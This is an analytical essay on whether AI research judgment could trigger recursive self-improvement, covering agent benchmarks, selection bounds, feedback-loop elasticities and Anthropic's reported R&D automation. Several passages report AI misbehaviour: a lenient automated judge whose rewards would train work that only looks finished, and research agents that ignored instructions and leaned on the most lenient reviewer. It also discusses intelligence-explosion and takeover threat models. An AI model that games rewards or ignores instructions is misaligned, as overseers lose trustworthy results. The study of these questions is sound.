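One of the new jobs is to file an expense claim. The agent has to find the right amount among messy receipts, notice an email that arrives partway through and changes the task, recover an employee's details from an earlier report, and spot an inconsistency and ask the user about it. The agents in the study forgot constraints, missed new information, guessed when they should have asked, and spent less than 7% of their effort finding and repairing their own mistakes. They rarely failed because they couldn't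 click a button or write code.

Those are mostly failures to keep track of what matters, by models that were already very good at mathematics and programming. A lack of checks doesn't explain them well either, since programs can grade nearly 90% of the benchmark's total score without a model's judgment. The jobs are long, and much of the relevant information is hidden until the agent looks for it, so they require a kind of selection that models don't learn from the printer problem. Stronger models have come out since, so the 20.6% only reflects results as of mid-2026.

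Physical work seems to lag even further. METR (2026) estimates Claude Sonnet 4.5's horizon for making coffee in the real world at about two minutes. Progress has been quick since then, and some of it may be transfer. Anthropic claims, in a passage quoted in thezvi's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*, that Claude Fable 5.2 is substantially better than earlier Claude models at controlling robots, even on tasks it was never explicitly trained on. It also outperformed most systems built specifically for robots on a simulated two-armed robot test.

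If the claim is right, it is the most striking example of distant transfer so far. But it comes from the company that sells the model, and the word "explicitly" does not rule out training on closely related tasks. Systems made for robots are also improving. PYMNTS's *Anthropic’s Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that Google DeepMind's Gemini Robotics 2.5 sorted parts on working Mercedes-Benz production lines with a 96% success rate, though this is one narrow job in a controlled setting.

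### Paid work and the size of the lag

Freelance projects are a harder test of breadth, because a client judges the finished work. Epoch AI's *Remote Labor Index* describes a benchmark created by the Center for AI Safety and Scale AI, with 240 real projects in 23 fields, from architecture to video animation. The main score is the share of projects in which human judges consider the AI's work at least as good as the professional's.

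When the index came out in October 2025, the best system scored 2.5%. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* reports 15.8% for Claude Fable 5, and *Gaat AI al het thuiswerk overnemen?* (2026), from the Dutch news site Welingelichte Kringen, dates that record to July 2026. In the 10 November ranking, Claude Fable 5.2 scored 41.3%, GPT-6 Astra, the best model from another company, scored 20.8%, and Fable 5.1 scored 17.9%.

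The best score had been doubling roughly every three and a half months, which would have taken it to about 36% by November anyway, so the rise from 17.9% to 41.3% between two versions of one model is less of a jump than it looks. Acceptance rates can also magnify small improvements. If a project has 20 independent requirements and the client rejects any work that misses one, raising the chance of meeting each requirement from 92% to 96% lifts the acceptance rate from 19% to 44%. The July results also came with better supporting software, including a second agent that criticised the first one's work, so the rise since 2025 isn't all due to better models.

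The index also favors AI in one respect. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the index's projects are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean that AI could do a whole job.

Tasks from inside an organisation require the worker to find out more. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tested models on regular work at Epoch AI, such as graphic design and planning research, and required them to gather context. Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra had the highest average scores, at 65%. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that none of six models, including the two with the highest scores on the Capabilities Index, met the standard for an employee.

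Even so, models can now handle some very open instructions. In One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, Ethan Mollick told Fable 5.2 to start a business that would make at least $20,000 a year for 20 minutes of his time a month. Without being given a list of criteria for a good business, it screened 22 ideas and chose a service that would tell equipment sellers about planned park and water projects before they went out to bid. It then read public agendas from 201 local governments to write the first issues. The post can't yet show any profit, so it's unclear whether the model chose well. Mollick uses a definition of AGI that covers only intellectual tasks on a computer, and calls the model "almost" AGI because it still falls well behind people in important parts of many tasks.

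### Do gains spread only where success can be checked?

Gains clearly don't reach every domain at once, but the freelance results are good evidence that they extend beyond tasks where a program can check the answer. According to Welingelichte Kringen, models do best at audio, images, written reports, and finding and organising data. No simple program can tell whether a client will like a logo. Programming projects often fail, although programming is one of the easiest subjects to train with automatic checks. The Center for AI Safety also found that models were no less likely to succeed on projects that took a professional longer. Something other than length and checkability must explain much of the difference in success between projects.

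Mertens, Kuzee and colleagues (2026), in *Crashing Waves vs. Rising Tides*, looked for sudden gains across a much larger set of work. They collected over 60,000 evaluations in which experienced workers judged AI performance on more than 6,000 text-based tasks from a US government catalogue of occupations. They found little evidence of abrupt jumps in narrow groups of tasks, and mostly saw broad, continuous improvement. They included only tasks that a language model could plausibly attempt, so the results don't cover work such as plumbing or nursing.

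A lag therefore fits the evidence better than either extreme, and how easily work can be checked affects how long the lag lasts. As METR points out, developers can turn anything a program can grade into a training task. They can do much less with work that only a person can judge. The Center for AI Safety built an automated judge for its freelance projects and adjusted it until its overall pass rate matched that of human judges on older models. But it passed far too many projects by newer models. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects, while people accepted 6.3%, so at least 65% of the work it passed wasn't good enough. A developer who used this judge as a reward would train the model to produce work that looks finished but isn't acceptable.

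The center attributes this to the judge having the same weaknesses as the models it grades. For example, the judge has to open and inspect a 3D model in the right program to notice that an attractive picture of a bathroom doesn't match it. The lag could shrink quickly if a model that gets better at inspecting work also provides better rewards for training the next one. The judge already ranked the models in nearly the right order, but its errors grew as the models improved, whereas a fast jump would require them to shrink.

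## AI research as a test of whether judgment speeds everything up

AI research differs from most fields because better judgment could produce systems with better judgment, as well as better work. A system that was good at deciding which experiments to run would improve AI faster, and some of those improvements would make it better at deciding. This recursive self-improvement is the conjecture's most plausible route to a fast jump, because the skill wouldn't have to transfer to medicine or law before it started to compound.

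The mathematician I. J. Good described such a loop in 1965, when he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design even better machines and so cause an "intelligence explosion". *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) explains that the loop can run through AI agents, human researchers, automated tests and data centres, as long as each cycle's improvements add to the capacity for making more. No single program has to rewrite its own code. AI can also do a growing share of the research without creating such a loop.

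Research taste, the skill of choosing which experiments to run, is the skill from premise 2 applied to one field. An experiment is worth running only if its result could change what the researchers do next, which is the value of information again. Researchers have many experiments to choose from. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) cites an estimate that only 10% of the computing power OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went into final training runs, with the other 90% going into experiments.

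### What perfect taste would be worth

Suppose a research team spends 30 days of a project deciding what to try and 70 days writing code, running experiments and analysing the results. A system that made every decision instantly would cut the project from 100 days to 70, so faster decisions alone could make it at most 1.43 times as fast.

This is an example of Amdahl's law, which says that the parts of a process you don't speed up limit how fast the whole can go. The same limit applies at Anthropic, where Claude produces so much code that human review of it has become the bottleneck, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*.

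The limit rises if the other work gets faster too. If AI cut the 70 days to 7 while people still needed 30 days to choose, the project would take 37 days, and choosing would take up 81% of that time. Making the choices instant would then speed up the project by another factor of 5.3. Taste therefore becomes more valuable as AI gets better at engineering, which fits the conjecture's picture of a system missing one ingredient.

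Good taste also reduces the number of experiments needed. If one experiment in ten succeeds, 100 experiments give 10 useful results. If choosing experiments better raises the success rate to one in two, the same 100 experiments give 50, five times as many. Further improvement can at most double that, because 100 experiments can't give more than 100 successes.

The gains from choosing faster and choosing better multiply. If each attempt takes 3 days to choose and 7 to carry out, and one in ten works, a success takes 100 days on average. With instant choice and a success rate of one in two, it takes 14 days, and with instant, perfect choice it takes 7. In this example, perfect, instant judgment makes research about 14 times faster, however intelligent the system is.

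This calculation counts every success as equally valuable, which favours the sceptic. A researcher with excellent taste might ignore ten small improvements and find one worth a hundred of them. The calculation neither limits such gains nor gives any reason to expect them.

### A bound on better selection

Luuk (2026), in *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, derives a more general limit. An agent chooses hypotheses from a pool in which a fraction *r* would turn out to be productive. With probability β, the agent picks the best productive hypothesis. Otherwise it picks at random. Its chance of making a productive choice is

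π(β) = β + (1 − β)r

The speed-up from replacing a worse chooser with a better one is the ratio of their chances:

M = [β_high + (1 − β_high)r] / [β_low + (1 − β_low)r]

Suppose an ordinary researcher has a β of 0.1 and a perfect one has a β of 1.

| Share of hypotheses that are productive | Ordinary researcher's success rate | Speed-up from perfect choice |
|---|---|---|
| Close to 0 | 10% | 10 |
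| 5% | 14.5% | 6.9 |
| 50% | 55% | 1.8 |
| 100% | 100% | 1 |

Taste hardly matters if most ideas work, but if almost none do, perfect taste can help by a factor of up to β_high/β_low. That ratio is 10 here, the same limit as in the example of the 100 experiments.

Luuk also ran 3,000 simulations in which agents worked through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could reach only after making others. Raising β from 0.1 to 0.9 can make agents at most 9 times as fast. With no useless hypotheses added to the pool, the better agents finished only 1.8 times as fast. In a digital setting where nine in ten hypotheses were useless by design, they finished 8.6 times as fast, in 10.5 units of time instead of 90.3. In a physical setting where each test took 100 times as long, they finished 8.9 times as fast, but progress was still slow, taking them 979 units.

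The bound depends on the strong assumptions that intelligence affects only which hypothesis the agent picks, that every test takes the same time for both agents, and that each test gives a yes or no answer about a single hypothesis. The formula also assumes that the productive share of the pool stays fixed, though in the simulations this share changes as agents use up hypotheses.

For AI research, the assumption about time is probably the weakest. Luuk replies that a better way of testing is itself a hypothesis that somebody has to test, which is true but only delays the gain. He concedes that better instruments could make later tests much faster, and that the simulations leave this out. If a laboratory learned to predict the result of a large training run from one that cost a hundredth as much, it could test 100 times as many ideas on the same budget. That gain would multiply any gain from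 better taste.

Luuk also thinks that more informative tests would add little, because a perfect chooser already wastes almost no tests. This doesn't seem to follow, since one training run can test several changes to a model at once. If ten changes are all good and don't interfere with each other, a perfect chooser who has to confirm them separately needs ten runs, while someone who tests them together might need one.

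The formula alone also doesn't give the ceiling for real researchers, because nobody has measured β for a human research team. The factor of 10 comes from setting β to 0.1. If β were 0.01, the ceiling would be a factor of 100. Luuk's argument is mainly about physical science, and he accepts that fast trial and error weakens it in purely digital fields. AI research is somewhere in between, since its experiments run on computers but can still take weeks.

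### When feedback accelerates and when it fades

If taste has a ceiling, it can't cause an intelligence explosion by itself. But it could strengthen a larger loop in which better algorithms produce more capable AI, which then finds better algorithms.

Cunningham and colleagues work out when that loop would keep accelerating without additional people or computing power. They call this a self-sustaining acceleration. In their notation, A is algorithmic efficiency, which doubles when training needs half as much computing power to reach the same ability. Ȧ is the rate at which A improves, and C is the capability of the AI systems. An elasticity, written ε, is the percentage by which one quantity rises when another rises by 1%. The condition is

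ε(Ȧ, A) + ε(Ȧ, C) × ε(C, A) > 1

The first term measures how past progress affects the search for more. In most industries it is well below 1, because ideas get harder to find. The other two terms measure how much AI capability speeds up discovery and how much capability rises when algorithms improve. The table shows what different totals would mean if the first doubling of efficiency took a year and the total stayed constant.

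| Total elasticity | First doubling | Second | Third | Fourth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 12 months | 17 months | 24 months | 34 months |
| 1 | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 1.5 | 12 months | 8.5 months | 6 months | 4.2 months |

With a total of 1.5, infinitely many doublings would fit into about 41 months. Something would stop this in practice, but the example shows why small differences in the elasticities matter so much. Good's conclusion also doesn't follow from his premise, because progress would slow down if the total were below 1, even if machines took over the design of machines completely.

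Now suppose that better taste makes research five times as productive when the total is 0.5. The first doubling takes 2.4 months, and efficiency rises 32-fold in 27 months. But each doubling still takes 1.4 times as long as the one before, so the sixth takes 13.6 months, longer than the first would have taken without the improvement. A one-off gain in taste can therefore speed up progress for a while, but progress then slows.

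Taste raises the total only if it keeps improving as the AI does, and if those improvements keep helping. It contributes while the success rate climbs from one in ten to one in two, but its contribution shrinks towards zero as the rate approaches 100%. Cunningham and colleagues describe other temporary "growth spurts" with the same cause. For example, software that uses a chip at 50% efficiency can improve at most twofold, however clever the system that rewrites it.

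A lack of taste could also hold the loop back. They give it as a reason AI agents might help with only some parts of research, which would leave progress dependent on a limited number of people. A shortage of computing power for experiments could have a similar effect, though it would also make choosing the right experiments more valuable.

The loop might also speed up only some abilities. AI could become much better at finding improvements that a program can check, while abilities that are harder to check, and that matter more to the economy, improved at about the old rate. Cunningham and colleagues think this kind of narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than a broad one. They add that a narrow system might still happen to find a more efficient way of learning that improved everything else. The fast jump would then come later than the conjecture proposes, and by a different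 route.

### Is the loop already strong enough?

Cunningham and colleagues attempt a rough answer with Epoch AI's Capabilities Index. They assume that algorithmic efficiency triples each year and that research inputs also roughly triple. On their estimates, doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points to a model's score. For the loop to sustain itself, those 4.5 points would therefore have to at least double effective research effort, or increase it by about 15% per point.

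The actual gain per point seems to be lower than the threshold. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when there was no conclusive evidence that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's staff have since estimated that Claude Mythos Preview makes them about four times as productive, or about 9% per point over 16 points. Reaching the threshold would have taken a roughly tenfold gain.

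Even the 9% is probably too high. It comes from people's own estimates, which Cunningham and colleagues think are very likely exaggerated. People's work is also only one part of research, so making staff four times as productive doesn't make research four times as fast. A METR survey, also based on self-reports, found gains of 1.4 to 2 times among technical workers. A doubling over the same 16 points would be only about 4% per point.

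The threshold is uncertain too. Cunningham and colleagues cite another estimate, which counts every stage of training and finds that efficiency improves tenfold a year. If that estimate is right and their other numbers hold, the threshold falls to about 7%, and Anthropic's self-reported gain would already exceed it. They also expect the return on each point to rise over time, since going from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than going from GPT-1 to GPT-2. Their calculation is therefore modest evidence that no self-sustaining acceleration had begun, but weak evidence about whether one will begin in the next year.

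### Agents that could do everything except choose

A more direct way to test taste is to give AI agents a real research question. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, gave agents questions from two unpublished papers submitted to NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. One question was about the structure and control of the personas that language models adopt. The other was how to detect when the data given to a certain kind of model had shifted away from what it was built to handle. The agents couldn't look up the answers, and the original researchers reviewed the results.

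For each question, an agent running Claude Opus 4.8 had six days and $3,000 to spend on the model, plus computing power for experiments. The agents reviewed the literature, repaired broken computing environments and ran hundreds of experiments. They did all the engineering except for one bug fix, which they needed from the people running the study. The original authors rejected both resulting papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6.

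The agents' first ideas were reasonable and resembled the human authors' early approaches, but their later choices were poor. The agent working on personas planned to spend 36 to 48 hours comparing three methods but stopped exploring after five hours, when the first method gave some basic positive results. The agent working on data shifts tried six approaches on small or artificial datasets and dismissed all of them within 14 hours. With more than 100 hours left, it settled on a paper arguing that the method it was looking for didn't exist. One of the human reviewers called this a "proof by example" fallacy.

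The agents' use of criticism shows even more clearly that they had the relevant information but misjudged its importance. They could send drafts to AI reviewers, which found many of the flaws that the human experts later considered most serious. But the AI reviews listed those flaws alongside many minor ones, and the agents gave them all similar weight. They added caveats when they needed to redesign the experiments, and they gave too much weight to the most lenient reviewer.

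This is some of the best evidence for premises 2 and 5 together. The agents already had the knowledge and engineering skill, and poor judgment seems to have wasted them. However, Kirgis and colleagues also found that agents ignored explicit instructions and had little sense of time. Both agents finished with more than half their model budget unspent. The team disagrees about whether the main failure was poor judgment, a lack of creativity or getting stuck on an early conclusion. If agents lack several of these abilities, an objective that trained only the choice of experiments would leave the other weaknesses in place.

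The team repeated the question about data shifts with GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's own Codex software. Sol found a dataset with real shifts, an improvement, but its experiments were still too small and it made no new contribution. It also had the opposite budget problem, using up its $3,000 in just over two days.

Two papers are a tiny sample. The reviewers knew that AI had written the work and had already answered the questions in their own way. Kirgis and colleagues also disclose that some of the core team are known for thinking runaway self-improvement unlikely in the near future. But the results didn't simply confirm the team's expectations. Before the experiment, nine of the eleven collaborators who answered the question expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't resolve, which proved too pessimistic about the engineering. Stronger models have appeared since. The team also couldn't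 test Claude Fable 5, Anthropic's strongest model at the time, because Anthropic had deliberately limited its ability to do frontier AI research.

Kirgis and colleagues also point to a possible training objective. Developers could use an AI reviewer's verdicts as rewards if it could reliably recognise good research. Their AI reviewer never accepted a draft in fifteen rounds. Both papers deserved rejection, so this is encouraging if the reviewer could tell that the drafts were bad, but a reviewer that rejected everything would have done equally well. Premise 3 needs evidence that the reviewer would also recognise a good paper.

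### What Anthropic reports about its own research

Change appears to be faster inside AI companies, but most of the numbers behind this come from the companies themselves. In September 2026, Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* proposed regular reporting on how much AI research is done by AI, how well people oversee AI agents and how companies divide their computing power.

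Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* explains the scale behind the main figure. Epoch AI developed the scale, which runs from AL0, where AI plays no part, to AL5, where AI works without human involvement. At AL3, AI can do large parts of a task under close human direction. At AL4, AI "leads", meaning it can complete most of a task from a high-level prompt while a person supervises. Anthropic judged from Slack messages and other internal records that Claude led 26% of its AI research and development in August, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, and none that Anthropic measured was at AL5.

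The table puts this beside other measures of AI's effect on research. METR's survey covers technical workers more generally.

| Measure | Result | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Code merged per Anthropic engineer per day, 2024 to mid-2026 | About 8 times as much | Anthropic's own figure |
| Productivity with Claude Mythos Preview | About 4 times as high | Estimates by Anthropic staff |
| Productivity of technical workers using AI | 1.4 to 2 times as high | Workers' estimates in METR's survey |
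| Research decisions on which Claude beat human researchers | 64% in April 2026, up from 50% for 2025 models | Anthropic's own assessment |
| AI research and development that Claude leads | 26%, up from under 1% in six months | Anthropic's own assessment |

Despite these gains, Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, reports no sustained doubling of the pace of progress due to AI. This finding is self-reported too, but it is consistent with a simple calculation. If AI made coding eight times as fast and coding took up less than 57% of the work, research as a whole would be less than twice as fast. Lines of code are a poor measure of progress in any case, since a bad idea can take as many lines as a good one.

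Ghaffary, in *Anthropic says Claude drives over 25% of its research and development*, calls the 26% figure the clearest indication yet that AI can help speed up the development of future models. The figure is clear evidence that people are delegating more, but much weaker evidence that development is faster. If Claude did 26% of the work instantly and everything else stayed the same, development would go 1.35 times as fast. In practice, the speedup would be smaller because Claude's work still takes time and someone has to supervise it.

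The 26% is also weak evidence about taste, because at AL4 a person can still decide what the task should be before giving Claude the high-level prompt. According to Mint, a system at AL5 would identify the problem itself, work out what to do about it, test a solution and put it into use. Doing this would require the judgment the conjecture is about.

The comparison of research decisions measures taste much more directly, and an improvement from 50% to 64% is good evidence that taste can improve. But the win rate doesn't show how much better the winning decisions were. It may also be easier to make one good decision inside a project that people have set up than to keep making them for six days. Small chances of error add up over a long project, as they did with the many requirements of a freelance job. A researcher who notices mistakes and backtracks can limit the damage, but the agents in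 Kirgis and colleagues' experiment were bad at backtracking.

METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which assesses an Anthropic report from February 2026, mentions research showing that it is hard to get well-calibrated answers to surveys of this kind. METR also criticises the report's overall argument for missing the possibility that AI could substantially speed up research before fully automating it. The absence of AL5 work is therefore only limited reassurance, and by the same logic, full automation wouldn't guarantee acceleration.

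Sarma and colleagues consider AI's effect on AI research the most relevant leading indicator of rapid gains in capability. They suggest that forecasters should revise the assumptions behind longer timelines if AI systems substantially automate more than 50% of the research. Claude's 26% is about half that threshold, but it counts work that Claude "leads", which may not be the same as work it "substantially automates".

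### Forecasts that disagree about the loop

The Decoder's *Anthropic says Claude now writes over 90% of its code* summarises three possible futures that Anthropic has described. In the first, the trend stalls, perhaps because energy or chips run short. Anthropic considers this unlikely because it sees no flattening so far. In the second, efficiency keeps rising while people continue to set the direction, and a company of 100 people can do the work of 10,000 or even 100,000. Anthropic thinks it is on this path. The third is full recursive self-improvement.

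On the middle path, human taste would become extremely valuable, because each person would direct the work of 100 or 1,000. Taste could also become the main bottleneck, unless AI also learned to make the choices that require it.

In May 2026, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark estimated a 60% chance that an AI system would be able to autonomously build its own successor by the end of 2028. In an August 2025 METR study, the median expert gave a 20% chance that growth in effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) would triple by 2029. The median superforecaster (someone with an excellent forecasting record) gave an 8% chance.

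These forecasts conflict less than they seem. A system could build its successor at the same pace as a human team, so Clark's prediction could come true without the pace tripling. The studies are also nine months apart, and AI's role in research changed a lot in that time.

A post on the blog Planned Obsolescence separates the two issues by supposing that AI automates all the intellectual work of science in mid-2028 and asking what happens next. On the fast view, AI research produces better AI researchers in a feedback loop that leads to vastly superhuman AI within months. That AI then takes months, weeks or days to develop technologies that would have taken people centuries. On the slow view, the feedback loop also needs machines to do the physical work of producing AI, such as making chips, so the transformation takes years.

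Most people who are sceptical of extreme risks from AI probably expect no takeoff at all, according to the post. In their view, automated science might speed up research modestly, or might be needed just to maintain the old pace as progress gets harder. This roughly corresponds to a total elasticity below 1 in Cunningham and colleagues' model. In that case, an AI with perfect research taste could make research several times as productive, with most of the gain going to harder problems.
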